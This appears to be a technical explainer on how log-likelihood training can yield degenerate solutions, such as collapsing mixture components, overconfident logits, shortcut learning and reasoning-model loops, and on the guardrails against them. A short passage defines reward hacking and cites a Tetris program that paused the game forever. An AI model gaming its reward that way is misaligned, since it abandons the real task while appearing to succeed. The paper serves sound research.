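# Why training on log-likelihood can produce degenerate actions, and the guardrails against it

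## What log-likelihood training rewards, and when it can be trusted

Log-likelihood training fits a probabilistic model to recorded data. The model takes a context and assigns a probability to everything that might come next. Training then adjusts the model's parameters so that what did come next gets a higher probability. Almost every large language model begins this way, by learning to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in recorded text. Many robot policies also begin this way, through behaviour cloning, in which engineers fit a policy to an expert's recorded actions, each paired with the observation that preceded it. The resulting models produce actions, meaning any outputs that have an effect, such as a token, a motor command, a tool call or a published forecast.

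The log-likelihood loss measures only how much probability the model gave to the recorded data. Training reinforces any change that raises this probability, whether or not the resulting behaviour is sensible. A better fit usually does improve behaviour, for mathematical reasons that hold under certain assumptions.

### The loss and its minimum

The negative log-likelihood (NLL), also called log loss or cross-entropy loss, is minus the logarithm of the probability that a model assigns to the recorded data. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat, and each additional nat means the probability is smaller by a factor of e. The loss on a recorded token is 0.693 nats if the model assigned it a probability of one half, 4.6 nats if the probability was one in a hundred, and zero if the probability was one. The probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given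 the ones before it, so the loss on the text is the sum of the losses on its tokens.

An optimiser lowers the average loss. The usual choice is gradient descent, which computes the slope of the loss with respect to every parameter, moves each parameter a small step downhill, and repeats with another batch of data:

θ ← θ − η ∇L(θ)

Here θ stands for the parameters, L for the loss and η for the step size.

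Suppose now that the data come from a distribution P and that the model's distribution is Q. Adding and subtracting log P(x) inside the average splits the expected loss in two:

E[−log Q(x)] = H(P) + KL(P‖Q), with x drawn from P

The first term, H(P) = −Σ P(x) log P(x), is the entropy of the data, which is the expected loss of a forecaster who knows P exactly. The second, KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log(P(x)/Q(x)), is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far Q departs from P. It is never negative, and it is zero only when Q equals P. Training cannot change the entropy, so it can lower the expected loss only by lowering the divergence, and the best forecast is the true distribution.

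Take an event that happens 70% of the time.

| Forecast | Loss if it happens | Loss if it does not | Expected loss (nats) | Excess over the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.082 |
| 0.7 | 0.357 | 1.204 | 0.611 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.105 | 2.303 | 0.765 | 0.154 |

The forecast of 0.7 has the lowest expected loss, 0.611 nats, which is the entropy of the event. Overstating the probability by 0.2 adds nearly twice as much expected loss as understating it by 0.2.

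A scoring rule is strictly proper when a forecaster gets the best expected score only by reporting the true distribution. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) uses this definition and gives the logarithmic score as one of its classical examples. Some natural-looking alternatives are not strictly proper. If the score were the probability given to what happened, a forecast of q for the event above would score 0.3 + 0.4q on average, so the best report would be 1. A score based only on whether the outcome forecast as most probable occurs would be the same for forecasts of 0.51 and 0.99.

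The log score also depends only on the probability given to the outcome that occurred. Aboulalaâ (2026) notes in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* that, up to rescaling, it is the only strictly proper rule with this property, which allows the loss to decompose token by token. Gneiting and Raftery point out that the score therefore gives no credit for near misses. If a driving policy chooses among discrete steering commands and gives the recorded one a probability of 0.8, its loss is the same whether the other 0.2 goes to a command one degree off or to one that turns into oncoming traffic.

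KL divergence is not symmetric. If the true rate is 0.7 and the forecast is 0.9, the divergence is 0.154 nats, but if the two are exchanged, it is 0.116. Likelihood training uses the direction that averages over the data, so the penalty is infinite when a model gives zero probability to something that occurs. The penalty for putting probability on things that never occur is much smaller. If a language model puts 3% of its probability on nonsense at every step and distributes the rest perfectly, its loss rises by only 0.03 nats per token. Yet a text of 500 sampled tokens will almost certainly contain at least one piece of nonsense.

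The entropy of real text is unknown, so we can't tell from a model's loss alone how much it could still improve. *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings* (2025) roughly estimates the entropy as the lowest average loss among many models, about 0.71 bits (0.49 nats) per byte. Strictly, this is an upper bound, since a better model could have a lower loss.

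### What the gradient contains

A network gives each candidate a score, the logit, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing by their sum. Write z for the logits, p for the resulting probabilities and y for the observed outcome, with 1 for the candidate that occurred and 0 for the rest. The loss is then −Σ y z + log Σ exp(z), and differentiating it, as *Multi-Token Prediction Done Right* (2026) does in a few lines, gives

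∂L/∂z = p − y

The gradient on the logits is the predicted probability minus the observed outcome. If an event has a true rate of 0.7 and the model forecasts 0.9, the gradient on the event's logit is −0.1 when the event happens and 0.9 when it does not. The average is 0.7 × (−0.1) + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.2, which is the amount by which the forecast is too high. Gradient descent keeps lowering the logit until the forecast reaches 0.7 and the average gradient is zero.

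Suppose a policy chooses among three commands, with probabilities of 0.7 for "go", 0.2 for "stop" and 0.1 for "slow", and the recorded action is "stop". The gradients are 0.7, −0.8 and 0.1. The update raises "stop" and lowers the other two in proportion to the probability they already had. The calculation does not include the fact that "go" would have hit a pedestrian while "slow" would have been harmless. *Diversity or Precision?* (2025) similarly describes cross-entropy as acting like a reward on the recorded token alone, with the alternatives losing probability only because the probabilities must sum to one.

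The log-likelihood loss has no term for the purpose of the action, harm, good sense, or the quality of the training data. If the model gave a mistaken entry a probability of 0.001, the gradient on that entry's logit has a magnitude of 0.999, about ten times that for a correct entry already predicted at 0.9. Aboulalaâ writes that "no term in its objective refers to the world". The loss calibrates the model's predictions of which token comes next, so a false sentence that people often write is a likely continuation.

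The full update passes this signal back through the network to all the parameters at once. Many different parameter changes can produce the same improvement in p, and they all reduce the loss by the same amount.

### Five conditions for trusting a low loss

Taken together, the following conditions are enough for a low loss to mean that the model behaves as its data do.

1. The likelihood has a finite and meaningful optimum. With a finite set of outcomes it always has a finite one, because no probability exceeds 1 and no loss falls below zero. Probability densities over continuous quantities have no such ceiling. Gneiting and Raftery recall a forecasting contest in 2005 in which the log score encouraged artificially high spikes of density on the target values.

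2. The learner can find that optimum. The decomposition shows that the true distribution is best among all distributions, but a network can represent only some of them, and gradient descent reaches only some of those. Aboulalaâ stresses both limits: the true distribution generally lies outside the model's family, and nothing guarantees that training arrives at the best member of it.

3. Whoever uses the model draws outputs from its distribution instead of maximising. Someone who always takes the most probable answer turns the well-fitted 0.7 into "yes" every time. As a forecast, "always yes" would have an infinite expected loss, so this way of using the model replaces the distribution that training fitted with one that training would have rejected.

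4. Inputs at the time of use resemble those in training. The loss weights each context by how often it occurs in the data. A context that never occurs has weight zero, and any behaviour there costs nothing.

5. The model neither produces nor influences what the loss scores. In ordinary training the record is complete before the model exists, and even the contexts come from the record and not from the model's own output. Once the model's actions shape the data, P depends on Q. The loss can then fall because the data moved towards the model.

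Each failure described below breaks at least one of these conditions, and often more than one. Meeting all five does not guarantee that the data are worth copying, because the model still repeats its source's errors as often as the source makes them. Aboulalaâ describes high probability as meaning "typical, not correct", and a low loss means good behaviour only where typical behaviour in the record is good.

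### Degenerate solutions, shortcuts and guardrails

A degenerate solution is a model setting or behaviour that scores well on the loss but fails at the task the loss is meant to represent. The density spike from the forecasting contest is an example because it gets an excellent score but gives almost no information about the quantity being forecast.

A shortcut is a rule that predicts the training data well without using what makes the right answer right. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) gives a simple example, a network trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and the moons in the other two corners. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout, but when the layout changed, its accuracy fell to chance because it had learned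 location instead of shape. Rules based on location, shape or the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller) all fit the training pictures, so the data didn't favor shape over the other two.

A guardrail is any change to the data, the loss, the model, the decoding (the step that turns probabilities into an output) or the permissions that is meant to rule out degenerate solutions or their effects. For the stars and moons, an engineer could change the data by scattering the shapes at random over the training pictures. The engineer could instead use a convolutional network, which applies the same pattern detectors at every position. Geirhos and colleagues note that this would prevent the shortcut. A guardrail can also be an extra round of training. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a technical report on six open language models, describes how long training on multi-step tasks left the small models prone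 to repetitive loops. The developers added a brief stage that trained the 3.7-billion- and 7-billion-parameter models on preference pairs mined from their own looping outputs.

Reward hacking is a related problem in reinforcement learning, where a model learns by trying actions and adjusting to increase the numerical reward it receives. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) defines it as optimisation that shifts probability towards outputs with a high proxy reward while the true objective gets worse. Geirhos and colleagues cite a program that was meant to learn Tetris but learned to pause the game so that it never lost. Fitting a model to recordings of human players would not have pushed it towards this behaviour, because nobody in the recordings pauses forever. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) draws a similar contrast between supervised learning that passively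 maps inputs to outputs and algorithms that learn through trial and error.

A reward hacker exploits a reward that ranks outcomes wrongly. The log score ranks forecasts correctly on average, so its failures come instead from the learner, the inputs, the decoding, or the model's influence on its own data. The two problems occur together when developers use a model's own likelihoods as the reward.

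### Where the conditions hold

Under the five conditions, the objective is sound. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) observes that models trained on log-likelihood have reliably improved with size, data and compute. It also treats reinforcement learning on right-or-wrong tasks as a first-order approximation to log-likelihood training. Current practice also relies on this objective. In *K2-Horizon*, next-token prediction gives the models most of their knowledge and accounts for most of the compute. The largest of the six models was pre-trained this way on 15.1 trillion tokens before any reinforcement learning.

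*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence that the fit extends beyond single tokens. The researchers asked language models trivia and mathematics questions, sampled 50 answers to each, grouped the answers by meaning, and took the largest group's share as the model's confidence. A model is calibrated in this sense if, for example, answers with 70% confidence are right 70% of the time. They ran more than 650 such evaluations on models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Base models, which are trained only to predict data, were well calibrated in nearly every case when they answered directly. Small base models were as well calibrated as large ones.

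Their explanation is based on the loss. Suppose a model is 70% confident on a class of questions and right on 60% of them. Shifting some probability away from its favoured answers would be an "easy win" that lowers the loss, so training should already have made that change. Part of this argument is proved and part is conjecture. It requires the correction to be easy to learn and the questions to resemble the training data. The test sampled the models' answers without maximising, so the good result comes from a setting where the conditions roughly hold.

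Calibration often failed when the setting changed. Many models with further tuning were overconfident. In one family, Nakkiran and colleagues compared a base model, a version fine-tuned on example answers with the ordinary log loss, and a version tuned further by Direct Preference Optimization. This last method learns from pairs of preferred and rejected answers, and its loss is not proper. Only the version tuned with it was badly miscalibrated. Base models also lost their calibration on mathematics when they wrote out a chain of thought, the reasoning text before an answer. They were underconfident in this case, because the most common answer was almost always right but had only a weak plurality.

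A simpler check compares a model's entropy, the average loss it would have if its predicted probabilities were correct, with its actual loss on data. The two are equal for a perfectly fitted model. *Divergence controls entropy in distillation* (2026) reports that they match for the OLMo 2 models on whatever data each was last trained on, and that fine-tuning on new data breaks the match on the original pre-training text. A model can therefore lose its fit to earlier data when it is trained on new data.

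Even a sound base model is an intermediate product. *No Second Run* (2026), an account of training a 30-billion-parameter model from scratch, found that the ranking of base models by benchmark score does not hold after further training, and the model's developers judged checkpoints by how well they did after a small amount of fine-tuning. Nakkiran and colleagues suggest that language models tend to be better calibrated than image classifiers because their developers usually watch the loss on held-out data and stop training before it rises. People who train classifiers care about the error rate and often keep training while that loss gets worse.

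## Likelihoods that can be improved without limit

Probability densities have no upper limit, so the loss on continuous data can fall far below zero. A model that spreads its probability evenly over an interval of width 0.001 has a density of 1,000 there, which gives a loss of −6.9 nats on any value inside it. A narrower interval gives a lower loss. If a model can keep narrowing its density around a recorded value without raising the loss on other data, the loss has no minimum, and an optimiser that keeps lowering it moves towards a useless model.

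### A mixture that collapses onto one point

A Gaussian mixture describes data as coming from several bell curves, each with its own mean, width and weight. With two components, the density is

q(x) = w N(x; μ₁, σ₁²) + (1 − w) N(x; μ₂, σ₂²), where N(x; μ, σ²) = exp(−(x − μ)²/2σ²) / (σ√(2π))

A single bell curve cannot shrink onto one data point, because the term (x − μ)²/2σ² would become enormous for all the others. In a mixture, a broad second component can cover those other points. If μ₁ equals one data point and σ₁ shrinks toward zero, the first component's contribution to the density at that point, w/(σ₁√(2π)), grows without limit, while every other point keeps at least the density that the broad component gives it.

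Suppose a standard bell curve (mean 0, width 1) fits 100 data points well, one of which lies at 0, and we add a spike there with a weight of 0.01. If no other point falls inside the spike, the total log-likelihood changes as follows, compared with the bell curve alone.

| Width of the spike | Change in total log-likelihood (nats) | Gain from the last tenfold cut |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | −0.31 | |
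| 0.001 | 1.40 | 1.71 |
| 0.0001 | 3.62 | 2.22 |
| 0.00001 | 5.91 | 2.29 |
| 0.000001 | 8.22 | 2.30 |

Once the spike supplies nearly all the density at its point, each tenfold cut in its width adds log 10, or about 2.30 nats, to the log-likelihood. This gain carries no information about the data. A new observation will almost never land in the spike, so its loss will almost always be 0.01 nats higher than under the plain bell curve, however narrow the spike becomes. The log score is still proper, since the spike worsens the average score over new data. The fault appears because the optimiser has only a finite record to fit.

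In *Penalized maximum likelihood for multivariate Gaussian mixture*, Snoussi and Mohammad-Djafari prove that such singularities exist for every data set. In several dimensions there are infinitely many singularities, because a component only has to become flat in one direction. When they drew 100 samples from a mixture of ten Gaussians arranged in a circle and fitted ten components by maximum likelihood, the fit converged to sharp spikes. They note that the problem is more common with more dimensions or fewer samples.

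The standard fitting procedure, the expectation–maximisation (EM) algorithm, can make this problem worse. It alternates between assigning points to components in proportion to their densities and refitting each component to the points assigned to it. A component left with one point gets that point as its mean and a variance near zero, which raises its density there and so increases its share of the point in the next assignment. *A data driven equivariant approach to constrained Gaussian mixture modeling* (2016) traces the unbounded likelihood back to work published in 1956. It cites a proof that EM converges extremely fast to a degenerate solution when it is near one, and also describes finite but spurious maxima, where a component has a very small variance and weight.

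### Floors and priors on the variance

A variance floor forbids any width below a chosen σ_min. It restricts the parameters without changing the likelihood formula, so no density can exceed 1/(σ_min√(2π)) and the loss has a lower limit. The value of the floor determines whether the best solution is useful. In the example above, the spike has no advantage over the plain bell curve with a floor of 0.01, but with a floor of 0.001 it is 1.40 nats ahead, and the optimiser will settle on a spike of that width. *Parsimonious mixtures of multivariate contaminated normal distributions* (2013) points out that users must choose such limits in advance and that the literature gives no rule of thumb for choosing them.

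Another restriction makes all the components share one variance, an option that *Component-weighted sparse group LASSO for finite mixture regression models* (2026) describes. Narrowing one component to a spike on a single point would then narrow all the others too, so the likelihood can't grow without limit as long as there are fewer components than distinct points. However, the model can no longer describe groups with different spreads.

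A prior adds a term to the objective. In one dimension, the same paper's version subtracts a multiple of S/σ² + log σ² for each component, where S is a variance computed from the middle half of the data. As σ shrinks, S/σ² grows much faster than the likelihood's logarithmic gain, so the penalty always wins. Snoussi and Mohammad-Djafari prove the equivalent result in many dimensions for a prior called the inverse Wishart. Their update for a component's covariance R shows how it works:

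R = (C + αJ/N) / (1 + β/N)

Here C is the covariance of the points assigned to the component, N is their effective number, and α, β and J are set by the user. With all three set to 1 in one dimension, a component that holds a single point (C = 0, N = 1) gets a variance of 0.5 instead of zero, while a component with 1,000 points and a variance of 4 gets 3.997. The prior removes the fault and barely affects components with many points, but it pulls the variances of small real clusters towards the user's guess.

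### Regression that predicts its own error

Many networks predict a mean μ(x) and a variance σ²(x) for each input, so that they can report how uncertain they are. Apart from a constant, the loss on one example is

L = ½ [log σ² + (y − μ)²/σ²]

For a residual r = y − μ, the loss is lowest when the variance is r², where it equals log|r| + ½. Each tenfold cut in the residual can therefore lower the loss by another 2.30 nats. If the network fits the example perfectly, only the log σ² term remains, and its slope with respect to σ² is 1/σ². *Deep Heteroskedastic Regression* (Jordahn, Harrison and colleagues, 2026) explains that this slope gets steeper as the variance shrinks, so the collapse accelerates.

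The resulting model gives near-certain predictions for inputs that were not in its training data. If it predicts a standard deviation of 0.01 and the prediction is off by 1, the loss is about 5,000 nats.

Wong-Toi, Boyd and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effect of Regularization on Nonparametric Mean-Variance Regression*, analyse this problem for functions flexible enough to fit any data. They write the precision 1/σ² as Λ and add separate penalties on the roughness (average squared slope) of the mean and precision functions. Without penalties, a stationary solution would have to satisfy both Λ(μ − y) = 0 and Λ(μ − y)² = 1, which is impossible. With only one penalty, the loss is still unbounded below. Their proof sets μ = y everywhere and Λ to a constant C, so the loss is −½ log C plus a finite roughness penalty and falls without limit as C grows.

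They conclude that both penalties are necessary. The same construction shows that the two together are not sufficient, because a constant precision has no roughness to penalize. Their proof that a minimum exists also assumes an upper limit on the precision (a variance floor), and that limit is what bounds the loss. They add that the expected loss over the true distribution does not diverge in this way when the targets contain real noise.

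A penalty on network weights can make the optimum finite but still leave the network overconfident. Suppose that a network fits its training data perfectly and sets its log-precision through a single parameter b. With a penalty of βb², the average loss is −b/2 + βb², which is lowest at b = 1/(4β). For β = 0.01, this corresponds to a predicted standard deviation of about 0.000004. If the engineers exempt b from the penalty, as they often do with such offsets, the loss can again decrease without limit.

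Wong-Toi and colleagues varied the strength of both penalties in experiments on simulated data, four standard regression data sets and a climate simulation. They found sharp transitions between models that fitted the noise, models that failed to fit the signal, and a fairly narrow stable region between them. Near the boundaries, two networks with identical settings could fall on opposite sides because of their random starting points. Searching along one diagonal of the grid of penalty strengths found good settings with far fewer training runs. On five of six data sets, the chosen models predicted the size of their own errors better than β-NLL, a common alternative that reweights each example by its predicted variance. On the housing data, however, the squared error of their predicted mean was 1.22, compared with 0.32 for β-NLL. A constant prediction would score about 1 on data scaled this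 way.

Jordahn and colleagues doubt that penalising the mean is the right remedy, because large networks often generalise well after fitting their training data perfectly, and tuning penalties on them takes a lot of computation. They freeze the trained mean and fit the variance on held-out data. The variance is then fitted to errors on new examples instead of training residuals that have shrunk to zero, so the loss has a lower limit unless a held-out residual is exactly zero. On one molecular property, 200 held-out examples were enough for the method to beat networks that learned the mean and variance together. On two large chemistry models trained on 100 million molecules, it lowered the test loss from 0.29 to −1.36 and from −0.35 to −1.94, compared with a single constant variance. The method requires setting some data aside, and β-NLL did better on a California housing data set.

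Weaker priors need more carefully chosen parameters. *Bayesian neural network correction of RANS turbulence models with uncertainty quantification* (2026), which corrects simulations of turbulent flow, places a Gamma prior on the predicted standard deviation σ. This adds −(a − 1) log σ + bσ to the loss, where the user chooses a and b. As σ approaches zero, the first term changes only as fast as the likelihood's log σ term, up to a constant factor, so with equal weights the prior reverses the collapse only if a is greater than 2.

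### Separable classes and growing logits

A classifier's loss cannot fall below zero, but it can still lack a minimum. With two classes, the loss on an example is log(1 + e^(−m)), where the margin m is the correct class's logit minus the other's. This loss is positive for every finite m. Training data are separable if some setting of the model's parameters gives every example a positive margin. With those parameters, multiplying all the logits by a constant above 1 lowers the loss on every training example without changing any predicted class.

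Suppose the true probability of the predicted class is 88% for some inputs, and the model gives them a logit margin of 2, which corresponds to that probability. If the training examples all happen to have the more likely label, multiplying the logits by five cuts their loss from 0.13 to 0.00005 nats per example and raises the model's confidence to 99.995%. On new data, the expected loss rises from 0.37 to 1.19 nats, because the 12% of cases with the other label now have a loss of 10 nats each.

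*Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression* (Wu, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) proves that this happens in general for a linear classifier with noisy labels and at least as many effective parameters as examples. Such data are almost surely separable. As gradient descent continues, the weights grow without limit, the log loss on new data goes to infinity, and the calibration error stays above a positive constant.

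Early stopping prevents the damage. Wu and colleagues show that, with the right stopping time, the excess loss and the calibration error both vanish as the data grow. But the fault remains in the loss, because early stopping only halts the optimiser on its way to infinity. The ideal stopping time in the proof also depends on the true parameters, which are unknown, so in practice engineers monitor a held-out loss. Jordahn and colleagues suspect that this can end training too early in mean-variance regression, where the held-out loss may reach its minimum before the mean has converged.

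Unlike early stopping, an L2 penalty, (λ/2)‖θ‖², changes the objective. For a linear classifier it gives a unique finite minimum, but its strength λ has to be tuned. Wu and colleagues also show that after t steps of gradient descent with step size η, the weights lie within 45 degrees of the L2-penalized solution with λ = 1/(ηt), and the ratio of their lengths is between 0.585 and 3.415.

Weight decay, as most large models use it, stops the margin from growing but still leaves the model unbelievably confident. It shrinks every parameter by a small fraction at each step, outside the loss. Meanwhile, the Adam optimiser divides each gradient by its recent size, so even a tiny gradient produces a full-sized step. *A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy* (Barron, Gnanapragasam and Tschannen, 2026) shows that these two effects balance when the margin reaches about log(1/ε), where ε is a small constant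 that Adam adds to the divisor. At the usual ε of 10⁻⁸ this is 18.4, which corresponds to a one in 100 million chance of being wrong. In the paper's experiments on small transformers, the margins levelled off there with weight decay and kept rising without it.

Large margins also cause rounding errors. In 32-bit arithmetic, a margin above 16.6 makes the correct class's gradient round to zero while the other classes' gradients stay nonzero. In one run without weight decay, Barron and colleagues saw test accuracy drop from 61% to 23% at this point, whereas a corrected formula reached 85%. *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* (Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues, 2025) found that once small networks fitted their training data perfectly, the gradient mostly scaled up the logits. Removing that part of the gradient made the networks generalise sooner.

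With noisy labels, the loss reaches its minimum at finite gaps between right and wrong logits. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) prove this in *Muon in Associative Memory Learning* for a linear model that stores question–answer pairs. With clean labels, the loss approaches zero only as every gap goes to infinity. If 10% of labels are redrawn at random from ten answers, the best gap is log(0.91/0.01), or about 4.5. The noise must be redrawn each time an example appears, because a flexible model can memorise a fixed set of wrong labels. The drawback is that the model is only 91% confident even where the answer is certain.

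### Which large models are exposed

Large language models train on log-likelihood without collapsing because their vocabulary is finite, which keeps the loss from falling below zero, and because real text is varied. Similar contexts have different continuations, so the best logits are finite. This protection is weaker when developers fine-tune repeatedly on a small data set, because a model that has memorised every answer can lower its loss only by becoming more confident.

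Models with continuous outputs lack the first protection. *This Time is Different* (2025), which presents a large forecasting model for time series, reports that its mixture output needed an extra loss on the point forecast, and calls the combination "critical for avoiding degenerate solutions". The extra loss does not depend on the width of a component, so alone it discourages the collapse but does not rule it out. *Fully Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which covers learning control from recorded data, keeps the predicted log-variances between learned soft limits. Because training can reduce the lower limit, it prevents the collapse only if something else keeps that limit from falling too far.

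The problem can be worse for robot policies that output a density over motor commands, because more data may not help. If an arm's recorded command is exactly zero whenever the arm rests, those frames contain no noise, and the policy can lower even its expected loss without limit by sharpening its prediction there. Predicting movements well lowers the loss by only a finite amount. Dividing each command's range into, say, 256 bins and predicting the bin restores the loss's lower bound of zero, but loses precision and the information that neighbouring bins are similar.

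Images raise the same problem, since pixels usually take whole-number values on which a continuous density can form spikes. The remedy is to add fresh uniform noise u between 0 and 1 to each value k during training. Because the logarithm is concave,

E[log q(k + u)] ≤ log ∫₀¹ q(k + u) du ≤ 0

The middle expression is the log of the probability that the model gives to the interval from k to k + 1, so the average loss cannot fall below zero. For measurements that are not whole numbers, adding fresh Gaussian noise with standard deviation s keeps the average loss at or above ½ log(2πe s²), which is −3.19 nats per number at s = 0.01. Both kinds of noise stop the loss from falling without limit, but the model learns a slightly blurred version of the original data.

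Fixing the variance at a constant also works. It turns the Gaussian loss into squared error, which cannot fall below zero, but the model then no longer estimates how uncertain each prediction is.

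## Why a learner that cannot tell the right action prefers an easy one

A model may be unable to reach the minimum of the loss, even when that minimum is finite and meaningful. If the model cannot tell which of several actions a situation calls for, log-likelihood training makes it spread its probability over all of them. The probability of an easy action that fits every situation is not divided this way, so that action can become the model's most probable one even when the right action is more common in the training data.

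### The proposition and its proof

Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) state this as a proposition in *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* Suppose there are n equally common kinds of context. Each kind i has its own hard action aᵢ, which appears in the data with probability 1 − p. An easy action a₀, shared by all the kinds, appears with probability p. In a mathematical proof, aᵢ might be the next logical step and a₀ a restatement of the problem. The learner cannot tell the kinds of context apart, so it must use the same action probabilities q₀, q₁, …, qₙ in all of them.

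In a context of kind i, its expected loss is −p log q₀ − (1 − p) log qᵢ. Averaging over the n kinds gives

L = −p log q₀ − ((1 − p)/n) Σ log qᵢ

The weights in this formula, p once and (1 − p)/n n times, add up to one. They are the frequencies of the actions in the data as a whole, and L is the expected loss of the forecast q on those frequencies. That loss is lowest when the forecast equals the frequencies, so the best this learner can do is

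q₀ = p and qᵢ = (1 − p)/n

If p = 0.3 and n = 5, the teacher (whoever produced the data) takes the right action 70% of the time. The student assigns a probability of 14% to the right action, 14% to each of the four wrong ones, and 30% to the easy action. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable action, so it picks the easy one every time.

In general, suppose the teacher takes the easy action with probability p and otherwise picks evenly among n actions that the learner can't tell apart. The learner then gives the easy action the highest probability when p > (1 − p)/n, or n > (1 − p)/p. For p = 0.3 the threshold is 2.33, so three indistinguishable actions are enough. For p = 0.1 the threshold is 9, so ten are enough.

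The student's loss is 1.74 nats, compared with 0.61 for a learner that can tell the contexts apart, a difference of (1 − p) log n. If the student gave all six actions equal probability, its loss would rise by 0.05 nats, and gradient descent would push it back towards favouring the easy one.

The result is worst when the easy action is cyclic, meaning it leads back to the same situation. A model that restates the problem faces the same choice again, and under greedy decoding it can repeat the restatement indefinitely.

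Real models can usually tell contexts apart partly, which makes the effective n smaller. The proposition also concerns whole steps, whereas greedy decoding chooses one token at a time. If all the candidate steps begin with the same word, that word gets their combined probability, so decoding may still start one of them.

### A first step that models fail to learn

In *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) built a small task with one hard choice. Several separate paths lead out from a central node, and the goal is at the end of one. The model receives the edges of this star graph in random order, along with the start and the goal, and must write the path between them. Working backwards from the goal is simple because only one edge leads into each node on the path.

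During training, the model predicts each node from the true earlier ones, a standard practice called teacher forcing. From the second step on, it can find the next node by looking up the only edge that leaves the previous one. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this shortcut the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that appeared to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's cues. The shortcut fails at the first step, where several edges leave the centre.

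Once the model has fitted the later nodes this way, the loss on the first node is the only remaining signal for learning to trace the path back from the goal. A procedure that gets one lookup in the chain wrong does no better on that node than a guess.

The researchers trained two transformers (the standard architecture for language models) and a Mamba model, which has a different design, on 200,000 graphs until the models fitted the training data perfectly. On new graphs of the same shape, accuracy was about 49% with two paths, 19–20% with five and 8–10% with ten, roughly what guessing the first step would give. When the researchers supplied a random first node, the models followed its path to the end at least 95% of the time. The same architectures scored at least 96% when trained to write the path in reverse, so they could represent the solution, but training in the forward direction did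 not find it.

The problem adds little to the average loss. With two paths of 20 nodes, a model that guesses the first step and gets everything else right has a loss of log 2, or 0.69 nats, per path. That is only 0.035 nats per token, even though half of its paths are wrong.

Later experiments confirmed the failure but narrowed its scope. In *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction* (2026), Huang, Zhou and colleagues found that next-token training stayed at 50% on two paths however much data they used. *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (2025) also attributes the failure to optimisation under this objective, even with sufficient data.

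Trainin, Abend and colleagues (2026) reached a different result in *Discrete Diffusion Models Exploit Asymmetry to Solve Lookahead Planning Tasks*. Ordinary next-token models trained on up to 50 million distinct examples exceeded 95% accuracy on most of the graphs tested when the loss was applied to both the path and the text describing the graph. With the loss on the path alone, the models did not converge with the same amount of data. Even the better method failed on some larger graphs. Diffusion models, which can fill in a sequence in any order, needed far fewer examples because they filled in the path backwards from the goal.

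Frydenlund (2025) argues in *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* that the shortcut is only part of the cause. Small models learned the task on small graphs when the training questions sometimes asked for a node partway along a path, or when the graphs varied in size. Both changes leave the shortcut available, but they also give the model easier versions of the problem, from which it can learn the backward search one step at a time. None of Frydenlund's methods scaled well to larger graphs. Frydenlund also warns against treating graph search as a stand-in for planning in natural text.

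The star graph therefore shows that next-token training can be very inefficient when the early choice depends on the end of the answer and the data contain no easier version of that choice. It doesn't show that such training is incapable of planning.

### Loops in reasoning models

Reasoning models write a long chain of thought before they answer. Developers often train smaller ones by distillation, in which a student model learns to predict text written by a stronger teacher model. Pipis and colleagues tested nine open reasoning models on problems from the 2024 and 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a high-school contest. They sampled 20 responses per problem at each setting and counted a response as looping if the same sequence of 30 tokens appeared at least 20 times.

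| Model | Looping responses under greedy decoding |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 Distilled Qwen, 1.5B parameters | 76% |
| The same, 7B | 49% |
| The same, 32B | 37% |
| DeepSeek-R1 Distilled Llama, 8B | 54% |
| OpenThinker3, 1.5B | 30% |
| OpenThinker3, 7B | 10% |
| QwQ-32B, the teacher of both OpenThinker3 models | 4% |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 43% |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 45% |

A perfect copy of QwQ-32B would loop in 4% of its responses, so the smaller OpenThinker3 model's 30% must come from errors in what it learned. It also looped more often on harder problems, in 51% of its responses to the hardest third and 13% of its responses to the easiest third.

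The Phi-4 models were an exception and looped more on easy problems. They often reached the answer and then got stuck generating introductions to it instead of presenting it. The additional reinforcement learning in the "plus" version made little difference to its loop rate.

The totals depend on how a loop is defined. A looser rule, which counts ten repeats of a ten-token run, would put QwQ-32B at 49%, but nearly all the extra cases the researchers inspected were harmless reuse of expressions. Stricter rules gave similar rankings.

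These rates show that the students learned imperfectly, but not that they spread their probability as in the proposition. A test of the 1.5B OpenThinker3 model provides more direct evidence. The model got stuck on a problem about pairing letters, repeating that each pair was in alphabetical order. The researchers cut its text just before the final loop and sampled 50 continuations from each of the student and the teacher, with moderate randomness. GPT-5 judged that one of the student's continuations contained a useful new insight, compared with 34 of the teacher's. The student was much less likely to make progress, as the proposition predicts, but the test did not measure how it divided its probability among the alternatives.

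### The same loop in a small graph

Pipis and colleagues tested the mechanism directly by turning the star graph into a random walk. They added a start node before the centre and trained a transformer with 85 million parameters on walks that, at each step, moved towards the goal with probability 0.7 and jumped back to the start with probability 0.3. With five paths, a model at the centre that cannot identify the right one should assign a probability of 14% to each path and 30% to the jump.

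With longer paths, greedy decoding mostly alternated between the start and the centre, and reached the goal in only 5.48% of cases, well below the 20% expected from guessing a path. With shorter paths, which make the first choice easier to learn, accuracy was nearly perfect and the alternation disappeared.

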